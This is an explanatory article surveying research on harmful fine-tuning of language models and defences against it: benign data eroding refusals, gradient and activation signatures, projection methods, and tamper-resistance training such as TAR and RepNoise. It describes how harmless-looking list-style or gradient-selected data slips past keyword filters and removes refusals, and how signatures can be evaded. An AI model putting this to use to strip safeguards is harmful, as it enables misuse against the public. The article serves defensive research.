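# Whether legitimate customization can survive protections against harmful fine-tuning

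## Fine-tuning, safeguards and how to measure lost customization

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Companies and researchers customize a language model by fine-tuning it to do a legitimate task, such as drafting insurance letters in a house style or answering questions about tax law, better than it did as supplied. Harmful fine-tuning, whether deliberate or accidental, removes a model's safeguards (the trained properties that limit misuse) or teaches it hazardous skills.

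Researchers have proposed many protections against harmful fine-tuning. How much legitimate customization survives them depends on how much it has in common with harmful fine-tuning. The two share at least the arithmetic of a single training step.

### One gradient step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with the response the customer wants. For each token of that response, the training software computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

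The software then computes the gradient on a batch of such examples: for each weight, which way and how strongly it should move to reduce the error. A step moves all the weights a little that way. In the notation that Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, use for plain gradient descent,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because mathematicians define $\nabla L$ as pointing towards more error.

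If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, one training step changes the weight to 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The error falls by about 0.04, which is the learning rate times the squared gradient. A larger learning rate reduces the error faster until the step overshoots, at a point that depends on the curvature, meaning how quickly the error's slope changes as the weights move. Fine-tuning repeats this step on new batches of data, from a few times to many thousands.

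### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each customized version takes as much storage as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Their method freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ (size $d \times r$) and $A$ (size $r \times k$). The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, and the model computes with

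$$W + BA$$

The user picks a small rank $r$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that size holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. Its adapter holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues put the file for one customized version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, at 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes.

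Adapters matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning on the tasks Hu and colleagues tried. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, the model RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with an adapter and 88.9 with full fine-tuning. Those tasks are fairly easy by now, and Hu and colleagues expected harder ones to need more trainable weights. As the rank rises, an adapter approaches the flexibility of full fine-tuning. A user can also add $BA$ into $W$ after training and share the result, which looks like an ordinary model. Some protections let customers train only adapters, or limit which adapters they can train. An adapter's flexibility and the ability to merge it into the model both affect how much those protections restrict customization and how well they work.

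### Refusing and not knowing

Safeguards in a model's weights can make it refuse harmful requests or leave it without the hazardous knowledge needed to answer them usefully. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge and compliance separately, then multiplies the two scores. The knowledge score is accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The compliance score is the rate at which the model complies with openly dangerous requests. The toolkit takes WMDP answers from the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, so it can measure knowledge even in a model that would otherwise refuse to answer.

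Refusal training lowers only the compliance rate. If a model answers 60% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, the product of the two rates is 0.03. Removing the refusals so that it complies with 90% raises the product to 0.54, though the model has learned nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the increase was greater in larger models, as one would expect if larger models know more.

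Missing knowledge should be harder to undo, because the attacker has to supply it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering hazardous material out of the data before the model first trained on it. Unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, falls between the two kinds. Dombrowski and colleagues note that fine-tuning can bring "unlearned" abilities back, which suggests that at least some unlearning hides knowledge without removing it.

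### Who holds the weights, and what they want

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. With a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the result. When OpenAI offered this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, customers could control only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) describes how much more a downloader can change, including the model's architecture and loss function. A service provider can screen the dataset, intervene during training and test the model afterwards, while the developer of an open-weight model has to build in any protection before release.

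The user's intention matters as much. In the accidental setting, people fine-tune on harmless data and remove safeguards without meaning to, while in the adversarial setting, an attacker tries to remove them. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a stress test for safeguards, draws the same distinction. A protection for the accidental setting has to survive ordinary training by someone who would welcome it, whereas one for the adversarial setting has to survive someone who can keep trying configurations until one works. Accidental removal can also help malicious users. Dombrowski and colleagues note that a well-meaning developer may publish a model whose refusals have worn away, which malicious users can then use without training anything.

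### Harmless data also wears down refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5, and counted the share that got the worst grade. Then they fine-tuned two models for a single pass on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, which they fine-tuned with Meta's recommended settings. Dolly, another harmless dataset, produced somewhat smaller rises in both models.

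Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over as few as 100 Alpaca examples. They report the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that drew a response a judge model marked unsafe) and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25%.

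| Model and method | Attack success as supplied | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU as supplied | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

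Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild next to the loss of refusals. That is fair for Qwen at 100 examples but understates the damage to Llama. A Llama model that scores 28.0% on MMLU is close to guessing, and a customer would probably reject it. The full fine-tuning rows therefore partly reflect rough training that no careful customizer would accept. The 31.8% from 2023 and the 75.4% also don't establish a trend, because the models, judges and training settings all differ. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally do more damage to refusals.

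The adapter rows look much better, especially for Qwen. But these benchmarks measure general ability, not how much the models learned from the 100 examples under either method. If an adapter changed a model less, the model may also have learned less from the examples.

*RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes constraining fine-tuning to preserve refusals, similarly reports that ordinary adapter training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than training on harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on harmless data suppressed refusals in models that take sound as input, even though the models could still detect harmful requests.

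Guo and colleagues found the same split inside Llama between detecting harmful requests and refusing them. They copied the last layer's internal state from the model with intact refusals into the model that had lost them, while both processed the same harmful prompt. This restored 96.9% of the original model's preference for refusing over complying. Training on just ten examples of refusals also brought attack success back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 examples did so after the 5,000-example runs. An honest customizer may therefore be able to fix accidental damage with a short repair and a test at the end, but an attacker will skip the repair.

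### Are customization and safeguard removal the same operation?

Legitimate customization and harmful fine-tuning use the same procedure. Qi and colleagues use one objective in all their experiments, which is to find the change to the weights that makes the wanted responses as probable as possible. Rosati and colleagues' formula for harmful training is the same objective with a harmful dataset. The gradient step is computed the same way whatever the examples are about. A protection that only makes steps less effective will therefore slow down both the insurer and the attacker, unless something about the data, the affected weights or the knowledge involved distinguishes them.

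Measurements so far show that harmless and harmful training change a model in partly overlapping ways. Harmless training often makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but seldom by as much as harmful training does. After five passes over 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave the worst-graded kind of response to 80.0% of the instructions, against 16.1% after one pass over the whole of Alpaca. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen with an adapter and saw hardly any overlap, even at 5,000 examples. Total overlap would make it impossible to protect a model while sparing customization, but in these results the overlap varies a good deal with the model, the method and the amount of training.

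Whether legitimate and harmful users need the same knowledge depends on the field. Somebody who tunes a model to sort insurance claims loses nothing if the model has never read about pathogens, but a vaccine laboratory may lose most of what it wanted. The WMDP questions illustrate the difficulty. They test knowledge close to weapons work, but Dombrowski and colleagues describe the questions themselves as benign, and much of that knowledge is ordinary for a biologist or a network engineer.

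### Retained customization

Rosati and colleagues set out conditions that a protected model should meet, two of which concern legitimate use. *Stability* means that the protected model, before any fine-tuning, performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original. *Trainability* means that fine-tuning on a harmless dataset improves the protected model about as much as the original, in a similar number of steps. They call trainability optional because a model that nobody can train still resists attackers. But they warn that without it, people with harmless aims would be under pressure to undo the protection to do their work.

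Retained customization turns trainability into a number. Fine-tune the protected model and the same model unprotected on the same harmless task, and divide the gains:

$$\text{retained customization} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}$$

$P$ is the protected model's score on the task and $U$ is the unprotected model's. A value of 1 means the customizer kept the full gain from fine-tuning despite the protection, and 0 means fine-tuning the protected model achieved nothing.

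Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort letters into 40 categories. The unprotected model sorts 50% correctly before fine-tuning and 90% after, a gain of 40 points. The protected model goes from 49% to 59%, a gain of 10 points. Retained customization is therefore 10/40 = 0.25. Someone who compared the models only before fine-tuning would see a one-point difference and conclude that the protection had done almost no harm.

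Many papers on defences report only that comparison, or emphasize it. Hossain and colleagues list the utility tests used for four defences, and most are general benchmarks such as MMLU, which measure stability. The newest papers tend to name the two aims separately, as Nguyen and colleagues do with "general utility" and "downstream trainability". Tests of trainability can also miss poor general performance. Hossain and colleagues found that a defence originally evaluated on downstream fine-tuning tasks left Llama models with very poor general scores before any fine-tuning.

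The ratio can mislead. If the protected model had started at 30% and reached 70%, retained customization would be 1.0 even though the insurer's model would finish 20 points below the unprotected one, so experimenters should report the raw scores too. If the unprotected model gains only a point or two, the ratio is mostly noise, which is one reason to follow Rosati and colleagues' advice to choose tasks that models do badly without training. The ratio also depends on the training budget, since a protected model that needs ten times as many steps to reach 90% scores 0.25 or 1.0 depending on when the experimenter stops. The learning rate that suits the original may not suit the protected version. In a fair test, experimenters look for good settings for each model and report the number of steps.

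The choice of task can affect the measured loss of customization more than anything else. A model trained without any virology might be nearly as customizable as an unrestricted model for writing insurance letters but much less so for designing vaccine trials, and an average over the two tasks would be inaccurate for both customers.

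## Telling harmful from benign fine-tuning by data, gradients and internal representations

A protection that stops the attacker but not the insurer needs a measurable difference between their training runs. Researchers have looked for one in the text of the training examples, in the gradients the examples produce, and in the activations, which are the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Each of these measures needs a cut-off, which will turn away honest customers if it is too strict and let through data that weakens the model's refusals if it is too loose.

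### What the examples say

A provider can search a customer's fine-tuning file for harmful requests and reject the entries that match, but *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) showed that examples that pass such a filter can still make a model answer harmful requests. He, Xia and Henderson used keyword matching to remove malicious prompts and openly harmful content from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of the remaining examples at a time. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful test requests that the model fully answered from 0% to 13.0%. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose activations were closest to those of known harmful data raised it to 71.0%, compared with 65.8% for 100 openly harmful examples.

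A human reviewer would probably have passed these examples, since the ones whose activations were closest to those of harmful examples were all lists or bullet points. Fine-tuning on random samples of 100 list-style and 100 arithmetic examples gave attack success rates of 39.4% and 56.3%. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers of 100 random examples as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They tentatively suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a response, so a model that learns to open with "1." becomes less likely to open with an apology.

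A filter strict enough to catch this data would reject recipes, checklists and school arithmetic, which honest customers wouldn't accept. Filtering by text therefore offers little protection against accidental damage, though it can still catch an attacker who uploads openly harmful examples.

### Which way the gradients point

An example's gradient says more about its likely effect. If a model takes one small training step on example $z$, its error on some other example $z'$ falls by about

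$$\eta\; g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ the gradient. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on $z$ also teaches the model $z'$. So if $z'$ is a helpful answer to a harmful request, $z$ teaches some compliance, whatever its text is about. Most researchers report the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both gradients to length 1. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction.

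He and colleagues scored each harmless example with

$$s(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient of a few harmful requests with compliant answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for the same requests with refusals. Without the second term, the ranking failed, and the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the highest-scoring ones (53.1% against 46.6%). With both terms, the top 100 gave 66.5% and the bottom 100 gave 3.8%.

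These differences in damage come from tiny differences in gradient direction. The cosine similarity with the harmful gradient was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. Because He and colleagues only ranked the examples and took the extremes, their method has no threshold or error rates. A reliable threshold would be hard to set among values so close together.

An honest customer could use the same ranking to drop the risky examples. On GSM8K, where the model began at 18.4% accuracy, fine-tuning on 100 random problems raised accuracy to 21.0% and attack success to 41.0%. Fine-tuning on the 100 problems ranked lowest gave 19.2% accuracy and 19.4% attack success. He et al. call the accuracies similar, but a gain of 0.8 points instead of 2.6 keeps only 31% of the improvement. Accuracy also varied between runs by more than a point, so the true share could be anywhere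 from none to all of it.

Later defences made data selection a routine step in training. SAFT (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) scores examples by the model's internal representations of them and removes those that look harmful. SEAL (Shen and colleagues, 2025) learns to rank the customer's examples, favouring those that leave the trained model safe. Both should help when a large clean dataset contains a few harmful examples, but much less if the clean examples also make the model less safe.

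Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on random subsets of harmless data, on the subsets whose gradients conflicted most with safety, and on those that conflicted least. All of them broke refusals to a comparable degree, with attack success of up to 85.7% after 100 examples. This contradicts the 3.8% that He and colleagues got from their bottom-ranked examples. The two studies used different models and training settings, and harsh enough training may break refusals whichever examples are chosen. Guo and colleagues interpret their results to mean that conflicting examples are sufficient but not necessary to break refusals. Either way, a customer can't rely on careful selection of examples to preserve refusals.

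### Removing the part that conflicts

A provider can also keep every example and edit the training steps. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at each step, $g_{\text{user}}$ from the customer's batch and $g_{\text{align}}$ from a batch of trusted safety examples. If their dot product is negative, the customer's step would weaken refusals, and the software subtracts the offending part:

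$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}$$

The result is perpendicular to $g_{\text{align}}$. The threshold is a cosine of zero, and above it the customer's gradient goes through untouched.

Suppose a harmless batch produces a gradient of length 10 whose cosine with the direction that weakens refusal is $c$. The software removes the part along that direction, which has length $10c$, and by Pythagoras the rest has length $10\sqrt{1-c^2}$. At $c = 0.3$, about 9.5 remains, or 95% of the original length. At $c = 0.8$, 6 remains, or 60%.

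The customer loses more learning than these percentages suggest. In plain gradient descent, a small step reduces the customer's error in proportion to $g_{\text{user}}\cdot g'_{\text{user}}$, so it achieves only $1-c^2$ of the reduction it otherwise would. That is 91% at $c = 0.3$ but only 36% at $c = 0.8$, where the customer would need nearly three times as many steps for the same early progress. More steps won't recover the removed direction if it is part of what the customer wants to teach.

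The measured cosines are much smaller in magnitude than either value. Yi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 between the safety gradient and the gradient from purely harmless data. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. Even at −0.16, projection leaves 98.7% of the gradient's length. Sentiment classification, arithmetic, database queries and the insurer's letters therefore probably have cosines below 0.3 in magnitude and lose little to projection. The legitimate tasks most likely to lose more are those whose examples answer requests that the supplied model refuses, such as explaining malware to a security team, advising a poison centre about overdoses, or writing abusive messages to train a moderation filter. This is an inference from how the safety gradient is defined, since none of these experiments included such a task.

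In their main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on a sentiment task with 5% to 25% harmful examples mixed in. After ordinary training, the model gave unsafe responses to 49.4% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 4.0% with their method. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 94.3% with ordinary training and 93.7% with their method. Their method also adds the safety gradient to every step, so some of the protection comes from continued training to refuse rather than from the projection.

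Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested harder tasks and found that the cosine between refusal gradients and mathematics or coding gradients stays near zero during training and often drops below it. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. A zero threshold would therefore be useless for deciding which customers are malicious. It works better as a trigger for projection, because a false alarm removes only a small part of one step of an honest customer's training.

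Zhang and colleagues' version estimates the safety gradient from a single refusal, finds its strongest directions within each block of weights, and removes about ten of them from the customer's gradient whenever the two gradients conflict. The table gives their scores, in percent, after five passes over the data. The mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K. The coding score measures how many words a generated database query shares with a reference query, so a high score doesn't mean the query runs.

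| Model and task | Score as supplied | Ordinary fine-tuning | With projection | Retained customization | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 76.7 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 0.98 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 26.4 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 1.00 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 28.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 1.00 | 29.4 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, coding | 12.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 0.99 | 34.5 | 4.2 |
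| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 70.6 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 1.00 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 78.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 1.00 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

On these two tasks, projection has almost no downside for the customer. Attack success even ended lower than it started, most clearly for Mistral, which began at 23.6%. One possible downside is that the models now refuse more harmless requests too, which attack success doesn't measure.

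Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that projection barely slows learning. If the software removes $k$ of $r$ possible directions in a block of weights, at least $1 - k/r$ of the gradient's squared length should survive on average. With 10 directions out of 4,096, that is 99.8%. The proof assumes that the removed directions are random with respect to the customer's gradient, but they found that the two are often opposed. The proof therefore doesn't cover the customers whose learning projection slows most, and the case for projection rests on the experiments.

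When the safety gradient conflicts with the customer's during training, *NeuronGuard* picks at random which one to correct. This interferes less with customization than always correcting the customer's gradient, though it presumably gives up some safety.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training on a harmless task can begin perpendicular to the safety directions and still bend towards them, because the curvature of the customer's error changes the direction of later gradients as the weights move. A defence that only checks the first-order direction misses this. The paper derives a law in which the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling a run would multiply the loss by 16. Zhang and colleagues recompute the safety gradient at every step, which should correct some of the bending, but their analysis still allows a small second-order drift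 each time. In their ordinary coding runs on Llama, attack success rose from 28.5% after five passes to 45.0% after twenty. That is much slower than fourth-power growth, although attack success is a different quantity from the loss in the law.

All of these methods also need the provider to run the training, so they can't protect a downloaded model.

### Which activations the examples produce

Comparing activations takes less computation than comparing gradients, because each example only has to be run through the model once. He and colleagues took the last layer's activation at the final token of each example and computed its cosine similarity with the same activation for harmful examples. On Alpaca, the examples selected this way were slightly more damaging than those selected by gradients. On GSM8K the ranking was reversed, with the 100 problems closest to harmful data giving 18.3% attack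 success and the 100 furthest away giving 47.3%.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, set an explicit threshold. They collect the activations of a reference set of harmful examples and find the directions in which those activations have almost no component. From these directions they build a matrix $W$. For a new example with activation $h$, they compute

$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

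which is roughly the share of the activation that lies where harmful examples never go. A low ratio means that the example resembles the harmful set. They set the threshold at the highest ratio found among the harmful reference examples, so by construction it catches all of them. (The signature controls a gate that blocks learning, the Unidirectional Safety Gate, which the section on fine-tuning without the full model takes up.)

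The share of safe examples that passed depended on the reference set. With harmful examples from two standard test collections as the reference, 100% of safe examples passed in both Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the unsafe part of BeaverTails, a larger and more varied collection, 79% passed in Qwen and 69% in Llama. At those rates, a customer with 1,000 safe examples would lose about 210 to false alarms with Qwen and 310 with Llama. The blocked examples would be the ones nearest to harmful material, which a customer in a sensitive field may need most.

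GuardSpace, introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lets an adapter learn from every example but uses activations to confine its effect to directions that harmful prompts don't activate. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, over two text-classification tasks and GSM8K, it cut the average harmful score from the best earlier method's 8.1% to 2.4% and raised average task accuracy from 67.9% to 69.8%. The accuracy figures come from tasks whose prompts look nothing like harmful ones, but the adapter would have less room to change the model's answers for a toxicologist whose prompts activate many of the same directions as harmful prompts.

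### When user data resembles the safety training

How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals may depend on how similar the customer's data is to the data that taught the model to refuse. To test this, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2 base models, which have no refusal training, on general instruction data plus 1,000 or 5,000 refusal examples. For some models they chose the refusal examples whose activations were most similar to those of a planned customer task, and for others the least similar. Then they fine-tuned each model on that task and counted the harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response.

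Dissimilar safety data generally held up better. The largest reported gap was 10.33 points, for example in the 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on summaries of chat conversations, where the unsafe share was 80.3% after similar safety data and 70.0% after dissimilar data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gaps on harmless tasks were only 3 to 7 points. Using more safety data worked better than selecting it carefully. With all 7,774 examples, the smaller model's unsafe share after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%, against 39.7% for the best selection of 5,000. Neither model stayed safe after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. In the smaller model, the choice of safety data made almost no difference, and the unsafe share ended between 67% and 77% in every version trained on a selection. In the larger model, with 1,000 refusal examples, dissimilar data lowered the share only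 from 89.3% to 77.7%.

This protection barely affects how well the customer's model performs, since task scores after fine-tuning were nearly the same whichever safety data Hsiung and colleagues used. They suggest that a provider keep several versions of a model, each trained on different safety data, and give each customer the version whose safety data is least similar to the customer's file. They note that a provider could also use the similarity score to turn customers away. That would disadvantage anyone whose ordinary work resembles safety training, such as a crisis helpline or a drug-information service.

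### One safety direction or several

Projection does little damage to other skills only if refusals occupy a few directions that those skills don't need. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that ten directions hold 85% of the squared strength of the refusal gradient in Llama, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for coding. Using a different measure, Guo and colleagues also found refusals more concentrated, with the strongest direction carrying 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. But when they used a standard rule to count the directions that mattered, they got 8 for refusals and 11 for science. Neither result supports a single safety direction, and by Guo's count refusals are spread over only slightly fewer directions than ordinary knowledge.

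A small subspace can carry both harmful and useful learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models by subtracting the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and taking the strongest directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the supposed safety directions from the change in weights. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. This worked worse than removing random directions, which reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but accuracy more slowly.

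They also compared, in pairs, the weight changes produced by useful, harmful and safety training. If safety had its own region of the weights, the harmful and safety changes should overlap most, because harmful training undoes safety training. That pair never overlapped most and sometimes overlapped least. They think the directions they isolated are those in which any training has a large effect. Harmful and helpful prompts also produce overlapping activations.

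These results seem to contradict the table above, where projection kept nearly all of the gain, but the experiments removed different things. Ponkshe and colleagues removed a fixed and often large set of directions from a finished model. Zhang, Ma and colleagues recompute about ten directions per block at every training step and remove them only when there is a conflict. The model also keeps training after each removal, so it can learn the task in another way. The evidence is therefore fairly strong against a fixed map of "safety weights" and much weaker against narrow corrections made during training. Even fixed directions don't fail in every model. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method that projects finished adapters onto such directions. Attack success stayed at 62% in a Llama model but fell from 49% to 4% in a Gemma model. How entangled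 safety is with other skills may depend on how the developer trained the model.

### Data unlike the reference set

All these signatures are built from existing examples, and many of the good results come from tests on similar examples. Yi and colleagues drew the harmful training data and the trusted safety examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails, and the test prompts from BeaverTails itself. With the two standard collections, Huang and colleagues used the same 100 harmful examples to build the signature and to attack the model. They found that harmful BeaverTails examples not used to build the signature still tended to have lower ratios than safe ones. But they warn that minor changes in data format can defeat the exact version of the signature, and that harmful examples that escape detection gradually shift the model's activations until the rest begin to escape too.

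Some signatures carry over to other kinds of harm and other models. He and colleagues built a signature from ten examples of illegal activity and used it to find harmless data that made the model comply with many other kinds of harmful request. The examples they picked using Llama-2-7B-Chat also did more damage than random ones to Llama-3-8B (57.0% against 25.9%) and Gemma-7B (49.3% against 34.2%). Zhang, Ma and colleagues used a single refusal to a generic question about bypassing safety checks. It pointed in much the same direction as a whole batch of refusals, and the protection held on a separate set of harmful requests. A model seems to refuse different things in a similar way, which makes refusal easier to recognize than harm in general.

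That also limits the gradient signatures, which detect data that weakens refusals but not data that teaches hazardous facts. A file of virology papers contains no harmful requests or compliant answers, so there is no particular reason to expect its gradient to oppose the refusal gradient. Projection would leave nearly all of that gradient in place, and the model would learn the virology whether the customer was developing vaccines or weapons.

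## Training a model to withstand harmful fine-tuning

Any resistance an open-weight model has to harmful fine-tuning must be in its weights at release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended to build in that resistance, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR repeatedly attacks the model during training and, after each attack, adjusts the weights so that the next one achieves less.

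They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks. Overwriting the weights with noise would satisfy that definition, so they also measure general ability. Their attacker can change the weights freely but has a limited budget, for example 500 fine-tuning steps. Someone with a large part of the computing power used to train the original model could train a new one without safeguards.

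### How TAR works

TAR starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues train the model so that hazardous text produces activations pointing towards random vectors, while they keep training it normally on other text. This step alone lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 59.4% on average, undoing most of the restriction.

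The second phase consists of 750 rounds. Each round begins with a simulated attack, called the inner loop, in which the software copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on hazardous text. It also saves the weights along the way, for example every fourth step, and treats each saved version as the result of a shorter attack.

The software then scores the attacked copies with a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack has failed. For hazardous knowledge, this loss is the negative of the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

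$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

With four possible tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of 1.39, while a model that gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17. An attacker wants the model to be confident about the right token, so high entropy after 64 steps means the model learned little from the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximizing the attacker's error directly, as earlier work on self-destructing models did. The model learned to make the error shoot up for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. When they maximized entropy instead, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its run.

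Next, the software has to work out how to change the original weights so that the attacked copies would score better. An exact answer would require tracing how each original weight influences all 64 steps, which is too expensive for a model with billions of weights. TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement instead. If the attack moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.48, and the loss at 0.48 would fall if the weight were higher, the software raises the original 0.50. Averaged over the $n$ saved copies $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(n)}$, the gradient is

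$$g_{\text{TR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla L_{\text{TR}}\big(\theta^{(k)}\big)$$

A second loss preserves the model's other abilities. On harmless text $x$ it adds the ordinary prediction error to the squared distance between the model's activations $h_\theta(x)$ and those of the model before this phase began, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = L(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

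The round ends with a single update that combines the two gradients:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\,\big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

The two $\lambda$ values set how much each aim counts. In the biosecurity model, Tamirisa and colleagues kept $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ at 1 and set $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to 4. Lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to 1 raised MMLU accuracy from 54.9% to 62.5%, but it also raised WMDP accuracy after attacks from 31.3% to 40.8%, so a developer who wants more resistance has to give up some general ability. The phase takes about 48,000 simulated attack steps (750 rounds of 64), which they ran on eight large GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters.

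### Representation noising

Rosati and colleagues published another defence in 2024, called representation noising or RepNoise, which involves no simulated attacks. Its loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{harmful}} + \beta\, L_{\text{noise}}$$

Minimizing the RepNoise loss keeps the error low on harmless data, raises it on harmful questions and answers, and pushes the activations that harmful data produces towards random noise. The noise term resembles the first phase of TAR. Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise to remove the harmful information at every layer so that an attacker would find nothing to recover, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues expect a first safeguard to fail, so TAR trains the model to make recovery difficult. RepNoise takes less compute, but its training doesn't test whether the model would withstand an attack.

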